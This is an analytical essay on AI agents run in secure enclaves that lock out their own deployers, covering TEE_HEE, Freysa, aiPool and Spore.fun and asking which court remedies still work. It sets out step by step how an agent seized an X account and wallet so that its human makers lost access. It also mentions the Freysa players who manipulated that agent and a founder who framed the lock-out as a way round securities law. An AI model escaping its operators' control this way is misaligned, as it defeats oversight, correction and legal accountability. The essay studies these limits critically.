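# AI agents sealed in secure hardware against their own deployers, and whether the law can still reach them

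## Secure hardware, digital credentials and legal remedies: the background

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message, buying a token or posting to social media, and other software carries them out. Since October 2024, some developers have run agents inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a part of a processor that prevents the machine's operator from reading or altering the program it runs. The enclave creates and keeps the agent's passwords and wallet keys. The deployer (the person or organisation that launched the agent) is then unable, temporarily or permanently, to post from its account, spend its money or rewrite its program.

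This arrangement, a lock-out, matters to lawyers because courts usually deal with a harmful machine through whoever owns or runs it. If that person is known but cannot control the machine, some court orders may achieve nothing. Which orders these are depends on how the hardware works, who else has power over the agent's accounts, and what a court does when it grants a remedy.

### Agents and the keys they hold

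A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. Software sends the model a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools. The model returns a plan and a request to use one of the tools. The software runs that tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) describe this cycle as plan, reason, act and observe in *Trustless Autonomy*, an interview study of people who build agents on blockchains and secure hardware. They note that open-source frameworks have made the loop trivial to set up.

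Ordinarily, at least two parties can stop an agent's loop. Most agents call a commercial model over the internet, and there is a charge for every call. The owner can stop paying, and, as Hu and colleagues point out, the company that supplies the model can ban the account. If the agent uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and run, the supplier can no longer cut it off, but someone still has to pay for the computer that runs the model.

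What an agent can do in the world depends on its credentials: the passwords, access tokens and private keys that let their holder act through an account or spend from a wallet. Control of a cryptocurrency wallet depends entirely on its private key, a long secret number. The coins exist only as a balance recorded against an address on a public ledger, the blockchain. To move them, the network requires a digital signature that matches the address, which only the private key can produce, and it does not check who used the key. If two people hold copies, either can empty the wallet before the other does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields, lists irreversible payments among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI, along with the freedom to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification.

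A social media account can be opened with its password, a reset link sent to the linked email address or phone, a session left open on someone's laptop, or an access token that the user once granted to another app. The company that runs the platform can also suspend the account whatever has happened to the password, whereas Bitcoin has no company in that position. Some banks have begun to use similar power against AI agents, blocking those operated by other firms from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

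An agent that trades needs a key to sign transactions. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, explains that a large model needs a powerful computer, usually someone else's, and that anyone who breaks into a remote server can reach a key stored there. One option is to split the key into shares across several machines, each running its own copy of the agent, which must agree before they jointly sign. Another is to keep the key on the user's phone, which signs only after checking a mathematical proof that the right program produced the transaction, though generating such proofs for advanced models still takes a great deal of computation. The post also considers putting the key and the whole agent inside a TEE.

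All of these designs protect the user from the server, but none locks out the user, who starts with the key and could keep a copy. To lock out the user as well, the enclave must generate the key itself, so that no earlier copy exists, and the program inside must contain no instruction that would release the key.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Whoever runs the machine, here called the host, can therefore read or change anything on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that access. The processor isolates and encrypts a region of memory, so an administrator who reads it from outside sees scrambled data.

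Isolation alone would not convince anyone at a distance, because a host could falsely claim to be using it. The processor therefore takes a measurement of the program as it loads. This is a hash, a short string of fixed length computed from all of the program's code. Changing a single character of the program gives a different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a second program with the same one, so the hash identifies exactly what was loaded into the enclave.

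The hardware then issues a signed certificate containing that fingerprint, a process known as remote attestation. Nous Research, an AI group that helped to build the first well-known locked agent, lists four fields that matter in the certificate:

- the hash of the complete software image, together with the settings passed to it at launch;
- a space that the program fills in for itself, usually with a result or with a public key it has just generated;
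- the hardware configuration, which shows whether the machine's low-level software is a version known to be secure;
- a chain of signatures leading back to the chip maker's own public key, in this case Intel's.

An outsider can check an agent by building the program from its published source code and comparing its hash with the one in the certificate. They follow the certificate's signatures back to the manufacturer, to rule out a forgery by the host, and check that the machine's low-level software is up to date. If the program wrote a public key in its own field of the certificate, and the agent's wallet address derives from that key, the outsider knows that this exact program created the wallet. They still have to read the code to find out whether the program could ever leak the private key.

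That last step is easy to skip, but everything depends on it. A program containing a line that emails the key to its deployer would pass every other check, because attestation establishes which program is running, not whether it is trustworthy or any good. The language model is harder still to check, because nobody can tell from its files what it will do. Hu and colleagues see a paradox: the hardware guarantees that outsiders cannot interfere with the agent, but the model inside remains prone to error, deception and invention, and sealing it in may make a bad decision more harmful because nobody can step in.

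An enclave also cannot stop its host from turning off the power, even if the host cannot read the agent's memory. In their survey, Allen and colleagues distinguish three properties that a trusted computer may have: integrity (nobody has tampered with the computation), confidentiality (nobody can see inside) and availability (it keeps running). TEEs provide integrity and confidentiality. For availability, Allen and colleagues look to blockchains, which many machines run together.

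Three product families come up often. Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) seals off part of a single application. Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) seals a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so developers can move ordinary software into it with little change. AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) does much the same on AMD's processors. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory and prevents the hypervisor from covertly altering or rearranging it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend this protection to the graphics processors that run large models. All of these products remain open to sophisticated attacks, as *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* warns of TEEs in general.

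### Why anyone wanted to be locked out

It is unusual to want to give up one's own passwords. The demand came largely from one episode in 2024 and had to do with money and credibility.

Andy Ayrey, who runs a digital consultancy, fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. On June 17, 2024, he gave the model an account on X under the name Truth Terminal. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen liked the bot and sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an unknown person launched GOAT, a memecoin built around one of the bot's running jokes. A memecoin is a token with no business behind it, and its price depends on attention. The bot endorsed GOAT, and strangers sent it some. By October 20 its holding of about 1.93 million tokens had been worth more than a million dollars (Lazar 2024, *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*).

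Reports from the time contradict Hu and colleagues' description of Truth Terminal as a chatbot that independently managed its account and wallet. Lazar reports that Ayrey filtered out racist posts and picked which messages the bot would answer, and that it could act only through him. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline from October 2024, says that the model wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them, and guesses that he had nudged the bot towards Andreessen. Ayrey himself said in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he selects among branches of the model's output and steers towards the novel ones. He also had custody of the wallet, so the supposed first AI millionaire could not have spent any money without him.

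Holders of the coin could not see any of this from outside. When the account made a spelling mistake, some took it as proof that a human was typing. A typo is very weak evidence, but people sold because they had nothing better to go on. GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20 within a day, then recovered to $0.33 after Ayrey explained that language models imitate the text they read, including its bad spelling. These figures come from a trade-press story, BeInCrypto's *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, and memecoin prices move for many reasons.

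Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. An operator's promise not to interfere does not solve it, because people cannot deliberately forget a password or prove that they have. An operator who once held the credentials can therefore always be suspected of using them. The group responded with TEE_HEE, an agent whose account and wallet credentials were generated inside an enclave.

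Buyers also worried about theft. A developer who holds the keys to an agent's wallet can sell all its tokens at once, keep the proceeds and collapse the price for everyone else. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people trust agents in this market because the agents hold the keys, "so it won't be dumped". Another, who works for a decentralised cloud provider, asked how anyone depositing money with an agent could otherwise be sure that it had no back door. Interviewees also described a general distrust of centralised companies. The study draws on thirteen interviews and ten recorded talks, nearly all from people who build, fund or research these systems, so it is better evidence of how the systems are promoted than of what buyers think.

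Locking the deployer out of the agent makes the deployer's promise not to interfere believable, because strangers no longer have to rely on the deployer's good character. But the hardware blocks the deployer whatever the reason, so a deployer who cannot take the agent's money for private gain also cannot recover it under a court order.

### What a court can do

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) defines a remedy as anything a court can do for someone who has been harmed or is threatened with harm. It distinguishes remedies, which are what the winner of a case gets, from the question of who wins. The paper covers machines in general and was written before anyone had sealed an agent against its deployer, but its inventory of remedies applies to sealed agents too.

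Damages are a payment meant to put the injured party where they would have been without the wrong. Collecting them requires a defendant who can pay, whether or not that defendant can still log in to the agent. Disgorgement instead takes away the wrongdoer's gains, even when this gives the claimant a windfall. It is not well suited to cases where the gains are in a wallet that the defendant cannot open.

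Punishment covers fines, imprisonment and punitive damages, which exceed the loss in order to condemn and deter. It requires a person to whom the sanction matters. Lemley and Casey observe that much of the law of deterrence relies on human traits such as the fear of jail, and that a robot will respond to a sanction only to the extent that someone has written it into the robot's algorithm.

An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop. A person who disobeys can be fined or jailed for contempt of court, but the order works only if there is a person able to obey it. A judge cannot solve this by ordering the machine to stop, since robots, in Lemley and Casey's words, "can't directly obey court orders not written in computer code", and turning a legal order into code that has the intended effect is harder than it sounds. Some evidence suggests that the ability to comply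 is already the weak point. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while for informational and economic harms the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. Two language models classified the incidents, so the proportions are best taken as rough.

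Seizure works differently because it is aimed at a thing. An officer takes custody of an asset such as a ship, smuggled goods or a bank balance, and an *in rem* action proceeds against the asset itself, whether or not its owner is known. The asset only has to be within reach. Lemley and Casey mention an early software example, a bot with a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin that bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport online before, in the press's words, "getting arrested".

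No legal system currently recognises software as an independent legal actor, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes, and liability typically falls on developers, deployers or operators. After a teenager's suicide, his family sued the developers of the chatbot he had used, and a federal judge in Florida let their product liability claims go ahead. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises two cases in which it may be impossible to find anyone to hold liable, one where the owner dies while the agent keeps running and one where the owner hides behind anonymous shell companies.

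The deployer of a locked agent may be easy to find, with a name, an address and a bank account. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) borrow the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, a right that others recognise, and control, which force or technology can supply without any right. An enclave takes away the deployer's control, but it does not alter legal title or cancel a debt. Someone may own an agent they cannot steer, a host may be able to switch off an agent that belongs to somebody else, and a deployer who can neither steer nor stop an agent may still be liable for what it does. This leaves the question of which court remedies fail when the deployer has no control left.

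## The TEE_HEE experiment: how the makers gave up an account and a wallet

On the afternoon of October 29, 2024, a program called TEE_HEE posted the address of an Ethereum wallet from the X account it was running, "error error ttyl". About an hour later its makers, from Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, announced it as a truly autonomous agent. If the design worked, none of them could post from the account or spend from the wallet for the next seven days, though they could still switch the system off.

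### What exclusive control means

Nous Research describes the agent as having "exclusive ownership" of its accounts. "Exclusive control" is more exact, because the experiment changed who could use the account but not who held legal title to it. A program has exclusive control of an account when only it holds a working credential and nobody else can obtain one.

The first half of that definition is easy to demonstrate by having the program post something or sign a message with its key. The second half requires that nobody else can do the same. No number of posts can prove that, because they would look the same if a developer had kept a copy of the password and not yet used it. A promise to forget the password can't prove it either, since nobody can forget on purpose.

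Xinyuan Sun, one of TEE_HEE's makers, later worked on the problem in game theory. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves evidence that it has done so. In one example, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days, knowing only that the most the customer would pay is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A pharmacist with a normal memory charges 0.3 on the first day and, if the customer buys, doubles the price on the second. The customer expects this, so buys on the first day only if the goods are worth at least 0.6 to them. The pharmacist earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If the pharmacist is certain to forget the customer overnight, and the customer believes this, the pharmacist charges 0.5 each day and earns more, 0.5 on average.

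People cannot make themselves forget on demand, though Schlegel and Sun argue that enclaves can make forgetting credible for software. The makers of TEE_HEE used a simpler method. They had a sealed program replace each password they knew with one they had never seen, so the old passwords no longer worked.

*Liquefaction* (2024), a paper on blockchain assets, uses the term "key encumbrance" for the general technique of having a program, instead of a person, decide what anyone may do with a key. Encumbrance can be partial. In one of the paper's examples, an owner rents out a key's voting rights to a briber and cannot vote with the key during the rental.

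Teleport's team had already tried a partial version on X. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, by Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, describes a livestreamed magic show where each volunteer lent their X account for a single post. An enclave held the access tokens, and a blockchain contract counted the posts so that the show could not post twice from the same account. The volunteers kept their passwords and could withdraw consent on the settings page. Sun and colleagues thought this was enough for a low-stakes performance. They suggested that other applications might need full encumbrance, where the original user keeps no access, and TEE_HEE took that approach.

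Both projects needed secure hardware because other cryptographic tools cannot keep a password from the person operating them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. But Sun and colleagues point out that whoever produces the proof must have the inputs, and so could steal the password. Splitting the password among several parties works only if they don't collude.

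### The wallet was the easy part

The program generated the wallet's private key inside the enclave and never sent it to any outside service. Nothing more was needed, because the wallet had no previous user whose access had to be cancelled, and Ethereum has no reset link or support desk that could issue a second key.

Nous Research notes that the wallet key alone could have made the agent provably autonomous in a limited sense. The program could have signed each message with its key, and readers could have agreed to count only signed posts as the agent's. The makers could then have kept the account's password without being able to forge the agent's posts. But they could still have deleted posts, or published unsigned ones to readers who did not check signatures. The makers wanted to hand over the account itself.

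### Closing every other way into the X account

An X account, unlike a new wallet, already has a human user by the time a program takes it over, and the password is only one of the ways in. The transfer went in this order:

1. The makers gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a mail provider that lets users open an account with no recovery address. The program ran a browser inside the enclave, confirmed that the mailbox had no recovery options, and changed its password to one it had just generated. The makers could no longer open the mailbox or get back into it through a second address.
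2. The program logged in to X and changed that password as well. The password the makers knew stopped working.
3. It changed the account's linked email address to the mailbox from the first step. Anyone who now clicked "forgot password" would send the reset link to a mailbox that the makers could not read.
4. It deleted any linked phone number, disconnected every app and ended every open session, so that no reset by phone, old access token or forgotten laptop could let anyone back in.
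5. It obtained a fresh access token for itself, with permission to read, post and send direct messages. From then on it used the token instead of the browser, which was tidier and less likely to set off X's checks for unusual activity.

The makers had to lose access to the mailbox before the program linked the X account to it. Otherwise, they could have asked X for a reset link and taken the account back. After the transfer, the program posted every thirty minutes.

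These steps shut out the makers but not the companies that supplied the email and X accounts. Whoever runs Cock.li's servers could presumably get into the mailbox and ask X for a new password, and X could suspend the account or give it to somebody else. Nous Research had considered running a mail server inside the enclave, which would have solved the first problem, but it chose Cock.li partly because its password change was easy to script.

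The access token may also have given the makers a way to stop the agent from posting. X issues such tokens to apps that belong to a registered developer account. After the magic show, Sun and colleagues listed as a weakness that the owner of that account could have revoked access and stopped the performance. TEE_HEE also needed a developer account, according to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024) preserves. If one of the makers owned it, they could probably have revoked the token, at least until the program logged in again with its password, but they still could not have posted in the agent's name.

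### What the certificate proved

The makers offered the enclave's attestation certificate as evidence that they had given up the account and the wallet. Three of its four main fields were the standard ones for verifying the program and the hardware. An enclave's program fills in the fourth field itself, and TEE_HEE's program used it to record the name of the X account.

The name in the certificate links the program to a particular account and shows that the takeover came before the certificate. The program was written to request a certificate containing the name only after it had taken over the account. The makers could have written another program that supplied the same name without changing any passwords, but it would have had a different hash, and the hardware will not sign a certificate that pairs one program's hash with another's output. A certificate with both the right hash and the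 account's name could therefore exist only if the original program had reached the step after the takeover.

Nous Research says the program produced the certificate immediately after resetting the account password. But it also describes the program changing the linked email and removing the phone number, apps and sessions after the password change. A careful checker would want to confirm in the code that the program produces the certificate only after completing those steps.

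The most detailed guide to checking TEE_HEE is *We Know the Truth of AI Agent* (2024), published the day after the launch by Phala, the company behind Dstack. The agent ran on Dstack, a framework that packages ordinary software into a sealed virtual machine with no administrator login or remote access. The guide lists four things for a sceptic to establish: that the hardware is genuine, that the machine started from a known operating system image, that this image has no back door, and that the machine then loaded the right program and nothing else.

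Intel's signature settles the first. For the others, Phala turns to four registers in the certificate that record how the machine started and what it loaded. The fourth is a running log. Each time the machine loads a component, the processor joins the register's old value to the component's hash and hashes the result:

new value = SHA-384(old value, followed by the new entry)

TEE_HEE's log had three entries, covering the file system, a settings file that named the program to run, and a certificate used by the framework. Nobody can remove or reorder an entry without changing the log's final value. Phala replayed the entries, and the result matched the value in the certificate.

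The makers couldn't publish the settings file, because they had also used it to pass API keys and other secrets to the program. Without the file, outsiders couldn't recompute its hash. Phala worked around this with a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the right hash contains, at the expected place, the line naming TEE_HEE's software package. The rest of the file, including the program's start-up settings, stayed hidden, and outsiders had to trust that nothing in it changed how the agent behaved.

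Two of the four registers in TEE_HEE's certificate are all zeros. In Phala's replay script, a register has this value when nothing has been recorded in it, yet Phala describes the first three registers as covering the core of the operating system and its initial files. There may be a harmless reason, but Phala does not give one. Phala suggests starting an identical machine and checking whether all the values match. A match would show that the zeros are normal for that version of Dstack, but not what, if anything, had measured the missing parts.

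Outsiders also could not fully confirm that the software they could download was built from the source code they could read. Nous Research said that anybody could take the public code and reproduce the measurement. Phala conceded a day later that the operating system image was not yet fully reproducible, so two people who built it from the same source might get files with different hashes. It also encouraged developers to make the package containing the agent's own program fully reproducible in future. A sceptic could take the finished files apart to look for a back door, but this is much slower than reading the source and easier to get wrong.

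In the makers' announcement, the links to three files a checker needs were still marked "TODO": the certificate, the package containing the agent's program, and the image of the virtual machine. Within about a day, a post by Phala supplied the certificate and the image, and gave the package's exact hash so that readers could find it on Docker Hub, a public library of such packages.

A person who followed Phala's instructions would also have relied on Phala's own software to read the certificate. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* left that tool out of scope and recommended a separate review, but it reported that the tool did not check whether the issuer had revoked a certificate, for example after a leak. The audit shows that people were relying on checking tools that no outsider had yet examined thoroughly. It may concern a different version from the one used in October 2024, so it is not evidence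 of a problem with TEE_HEE's certificate.

The evidence that the makers could not get into the account is good, and far better than anything Truth Terminal's followers had, but it falls short of the proof promised in the announcement.

### Fully autonomous, for a week

The makers described TEE_HEE as provably and fully autonomous. Their README required the transfer of control to be technically irreversible, and Flashbots' weekly newsletter, *The MEV Letter*, repeated "fully autonomous" without qualification. But the makers' announcement and README also contain three admissions that substantially weaken the claim.

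The first is a timer. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials to a log that the human administrator could read. The administrator could then take the account back or pass it to a new agent. Nous Research presents this as a safety feature, and it is a sensible one for a first attempt, but it means the transfer was not irreversible, since the makers were locked out of the account for only a week.

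The timer also limits what anyone can learn from the certificate, which records what had happened by the time the processor signed it. Someone who checked it on the eighth day would get the same valid result as on the first, even though the timer had run out and the administrator might be logged in to the account. Only someone who read the code or the announcement's section on safety would know that the exclusive control had an end date.

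The makers also admit that they could have unplugged the one machine TEE_HEE ran on. They could therefore stop the agent even during the week when they could not speak for it. If a court had ordered them that week to delete one defamatory post, they could not have complied, but they could easily have obeyed an order to shut the agent down. Posts already published would have stayed up until X removed them or the timer ran out.

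Nous Research does not say whether the wallet's key was stored anywhere that would survive a restart. If the key existed only in the machine's working memory, shutting the machine down would also have made any money in the wallet permanently inaccessible.

The third admission is that the language model ran outside the enclave. The enclave held the accounts, the agent's memory database and the loop that ran the agent, but every time the agent composed a post, the program sent a request to OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests to models run by various companies. Nous Research says it trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully.

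### Whose choices were they?

This third caveat affects what kind of claim the experiment could support. Exclusive control concerns who can use the account. Whether the AI's choices were its own is a separate question that depends on where the text came from and who shaped it.

An enclave can confirm that a reply came from OpenRouter, but not that OpenRouter produced it with the model the program requested, or with any model. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for all data that a trusted computer fetches from the web. The computer can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. If a person at OpenRouter, or at the company running the model, had typed TEE_HEE's posts by hand, the certificate would have looked the same. Nobody has suggested that this happened, but it would be the mechanical turk problem again, with the hidden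 human working at a supplier instead of for the makers.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents, says that claims about a whole system's integrity must be softened whenever the hardware covers only some of its parts. It also notes that many enclaves offer strong evidence of which program is running but weaker evidence about the continuity of its data, which would include an agent's memory. If a host could restart a machine with an older copy of that memory, the agent would continue from the earlier point with its program unchanged. TEE_HEE's makers kept its memory database inside the enclave, which protects it from editing, but their announcement does not discuss such a rollback.

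Running the model inside the enclave would have removed the need to trust OpenRouter, but it would not have shown that the choices were the agent's own in any strong sense. The makers chose the model, wrote the instructions around it and set it to post every thirty minutes. If they had instead sealed up a program that posted one of a comedian's four hundred jokes every half hour, it could have gone through the same transfer and obtained the same kind of certificate, and its control of the account would have been just as exclusive. Nous Research writes that an AI without such a certificate is only a "sophisticated puppet". The joke program would have the certificate and still be a puppet, because a comedian had written all its posts in advance.

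The wallet's key was also tied to the program, not to the model. If OpenRouter had quietly switched models halfway through the week, the same key would have kept signing for what appeared to be the same agent. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, observes that agents on blockchains generally have their identity in such a wrapper, outside the computation that produces their decisions. Suzuki built an agent in which a private key determines the neural network's weights, the numbers that govern its behaviour. The blockchain rejects any step taken with different weights. The agent ran for a little over two days on a test network. Its 416 weights are effectively random numbers generated from the key, whereas a language model has billions of weights set by training. The method therefore cannot yet give a trained language model its own key. Suzuki adds that the person running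 the machine could still halt the agent or seize it.

### Property as what one can defend

The makers compare the agent's memory, model and loop to a body, and its accounts and wallet to property. The body can be public as long as nobody can tamper with it, but the property must also be secret, because anyone who learns a password can use it. They write, "True property is defined by what one can independently defend." On this view, the enclave gives the agent property by letting it defend its secrets.

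This is roughly true of cryptocurrency, since the network accepts transactions from whoever has the key. Applied to property in general, it would mean that a burglar who changes the locks and keeps the family out owns the house. Property law exists largely to rule this out. It gives people claims to things they have lost and cannot recover themselves, and it lets them call on others to enforce those claims.

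TEE_HEE also falls short of its makers' own standard. It could keep its password from them, but it could not protect the machine that stored the password, and its own program would give up the account on the seventh day. It also controlled the X account only as long as X accepted the login. On its own, the agent could only keep a few strings of characters secret for a week, though this was enough to keep the makers out, as the experiment intended.

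### The token that outsiders launched

Thirty-four minutes after the announcement, somebody created a memecoin called $TEE on Ethereum. Its market value approached $50 million within six hours but had fallen to $20 million by the evening of October 31, according to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024). Some buyers made money, and many others lost it. Nous Research denied any connection with a token in its announcement, and the agent's profile on X included the same denial.

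ChainCatcher reports some grounds for suspicion, but none of them links the makers to the $TEE coin. The agent's first post gave its wallet address, which in that market practically invites people to send money. A user on X also pointed out that the first address to send money to the wallet had bought $TEE very early and kept most of it. But anyone can send money to a published address, and a speculator who wanted the coin to look official would have had good reason to do so.

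Phala overstated the evidence when it said that the attestation data made it easy to verify that the agent and the token had no connection. The certificate and the code can show that the sealed program did not issue the token, but not what the makers, their friends or anyone else bought that afternoon. For that, the public had only the makers' word, the kind of evidence the experiment was meant to replace.

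### After the seventh day

The timer was due to run out on November 5, 2024. No published record appears to show whether the program then printed the credentials as planned, or whether the makers took the account back or passed it to another agent. The copy of the README at Ecosyste.ms, dated November 7, still lists the account as live and describes the seven-day release as a feature, with no indication of whether it had happened. Someone had updated the project's code earlier that day, so the makers had not abandoned it.

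The fate of the wallet is even less clear. Nous Research promised to release "the account credentials", which seems to have meant the X login, and does not mention the wallet's private key. If the program never released that key, the makers would have regained their X account but remained locked out of the wallet, and access to any money in it would have depended on a machine they could unplug. Ethereum's public ledger would show whether coins ever left the address, but not whether a program or a person signed the transfer.

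## Later agents and how far each locks its deployer out

For a week, TEE_HEE's makers could not act in their agent's name, though they could still have switched it off. Three more projects followed within two months. Freysa, which runs on Amazon's cloud, went online in November 2024. On December 24, a program called aiPool collected several million dollars for a token that did not yet exist. Spore.fun, a family of agents designed to reproduce without human help, opened the next day. Promoters called all of them autonomous or sovereign, but the people behind each project gave up different kinds of control.

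### Four powers over an agent

A person can have any of four practical powers over an agent:

- to use its credentials, and so post or pay in its name;
- to change its program, including the instructions that the program gives to the language model;
- to stop it, for an hour or for good;
- to take its income, whether as fees, as tokens or as whatever is left when it shuts down.

None of these is the same as legal ownership, and a person can have one without the others. For example, a contract can give an investor part of an agent's income without any say in what the agent does.

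The power to change the program is the most important because it usually gives its holder the other powers too. Someone who can install a new version can add a line that prints the private key, sends the balance to their own wallet or ends the loop. A deployer who has no password but can update the program at will is locked out by little more than the time an update takes and the chance that somebody notices.

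The table shows who had each power, based on the projects' own statements and outside studies. It includes Truth Terminal, which had no enclave, for comparison.

| Agent | Use its credentials | Change its program | Stop it | Take its income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | Ayrey | Ayrey | Ayrey, who had custody of the wallet |
| TEE_HEE, first week | The program alone | Nobody | The makers, by unplugging it | Nobody |
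| Freysa | The program alone, according to its developers | Nobody, without losing the wallet | Probably whoever rents the Amazon machine | Unclear |
| aiPool | The program alone, according to its founder | The developers, at about 24 hours' delay, until the token launched | Probably whoever ran the server | The team planned to take a share of fees, and 10% of the tokens went to a separate wallet |
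| Spore.fun | The program alone | The developers issued patches, and token holders voted on offspring | The developers, as well as an automatic rule | Phala collected rent, and a dead agent's money went to its parent or a common fund |

### Freysa: a key made at start-up

Freysa went online on November 22, 2024, according to Coinranking's *What is Freysa (FAI)?*, and became known for a game in which players tried to talk it into handing over a prize pool. The agent runs in a Nitro enclave, Amazon's form of sealed virtual machine, according to a short description its developers published with their code, 0xfreysa's *nitriding-agent*. The program generates a random key pair when it starts, and the developers state that only the agent has the private key. Outsiders can check the code against an attestation certificate that Amazon signs.

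A key generated at start-up disappears when the machine stops, unless something has saved it. If the developers replaced Freysa's program, the new version would start with a different key and could not spend the money in the old version's wallet. This is a strong protection against tampering, but it also means that nobody can repair the program and keep the wallet, and that a power cut could make the money permanently inaccessible.

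Amazon also both runs Freysa's machine and signs the certificate, so a sceptic has to trust Amazon for both. Intel vouched for TEE_HEE's processor, and the people running that computer could not forge Intel's signature.

*Freysa AI Explained*, by the cryptocurrency payments firm Plisio, claims that even Freysa's deployers cannot override its wallet. This fits the published design if it means they cannot spend from the wallet, but they may well be able to stop the agent from spending. onchainlu's *Freysa* explains that the enclave signs each transaction, while software outside it handles the network connection and broadcasts the result. Whoever runs that software could presumably discard a signed payment, but could not redirect it, because changing the recipient would invalidate the signature.

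Plisio also says Freysa provides cryptographic proof that each reply came from the right model with the right instructions. In onchainlu's description, Freysa relies on a notary program in another Amazon enclave to certify where outside data came from. This should prevent the developers from inserting their own replies. The company that supplies the model could still send any text it liked, as OpenRouter could with TEE_HEE.

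The prize game points to another weakness that no enclave can fix. Players could make the program use Freysa's key for them by finding the right words, without obtaining the key themselves.

### aiPool: seven million dollars and a 24-hour delay

In a presale, buyers pay for a token before it exists. The developer may then keep the money, spend it on something else or never issue the token. In *AI agents solve the token pre-sale problem*, aiPool's founder, who goes by Skely, proposed that an agent collect the money instead, with its wallet key inside an enclave supplied by Phala. Skely complained that American law prohibits many such sales, and asked (in translation), "So the law doesn't allow humans to issue tokens…what about AI agents?" Skely therefore saw the lock-out partly as a way to make sales that a human could not legally make.

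Buyers were to send between 1 and 10 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to the agent's published address. The agent would use the money to open a trading pool for the new token, and would own that pool. It would also send tokens to the people it considered worthy, which in practice seems to have meant those who had sent the right amount.

ChainCatcher's *A tweet received 35,000 SOL, what is the AI-Pool* (2024) reports that buyers sent more than 10,000 SOL in under two hours and more than 35,000 SOL, worth nearly $7 million, after half a day. FX Leaders' *Crypto AI Agent Raises $7.5M in Hours Before Sudden X Suspension* gives a later total of nearly 38,000 SOL. Some buyers sent more than 500 SOL at once, fifty times the stated maximum. Skely called a halt when the balance was approaching 30,000 SOL, but people kept sending money because an ordinary wallet address cannot block deposits.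 Skely then announced that any extra would go into the trading pool, so a human was still publicly deciding what would happen to money that supposedly belonged to the agent. X suspended the accounts of both Skely and aiPool shortly afterwards.

An attestation certificate could show that the wallet's key came from the enclave and that Skely had no copy. But Skely's launch post lists several powers the team kept. A tenth of the token supply would go to a custodial wallet, held by somebody on the project's behalf, to pay for exchange listings and similar plans. The team would also take a share of the trading pool's fees, though Skely did not know how large. Until the token launched, a developer could change the rules by installing new code, which would take about 24 hours.

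Skely deserves credit for disclosing this and for conceding that the first version carried some risk of the developers running off with the money. But the delay gave buyers little protection. The tokens were due about a day after the sale opened, so a change could have taken nearly the whole sale to go through, and buyers who noticed it had no promise of a refund. The enclave protected buyers against a founder copying the key, but a founder could still rewrite the program until the launch.

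### Spore.fun: agents that pay rent and have children

Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala, created Spore.fun with Phala's team. In *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, Tong (2024) presented it as an arena where only AI would create AI and agents would have to make money or die. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months. They read 17,214 posts by the original agent, nearly 95 percent of which were replies to other accounts. They also traced the agent's descendants on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers for an hour each.

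An agent's life went like this:

1. The agent issued its own token on Pump.fun, a website for launching memecoins, and created its X credentials inside an enclave.
2. It posted jokes, price announcements and replies on X to attract buyers.
3. It paid Phala for its server out of the money its token had raised.
4. If the token's fully diluted valuation reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. Its program created a wallet and a token for each child and copied its own settings with random changes, for instance to how often the child would post.
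5. If the token missed that mark within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shut down, and its remaining money went into a common fund.

Fully diluted valuation is the latest token price multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist. If an agent issues a billion tokens and the last one sold for $0.0005, the valuation is $500,000, even if buyers have spent only a small fraction of that.

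Accounts of the rules differ. Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025), in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, report that a dead agent's assets went to its parent, and that each successful parent had two children. The original agent had two, Adam and Eve. But Adam and Eve had six between them, so they must have either bred again or followed a different rule. Four agents followed in the fourth generation and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, all thirteen descendants were dead. The original agent was still running, with a token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet.

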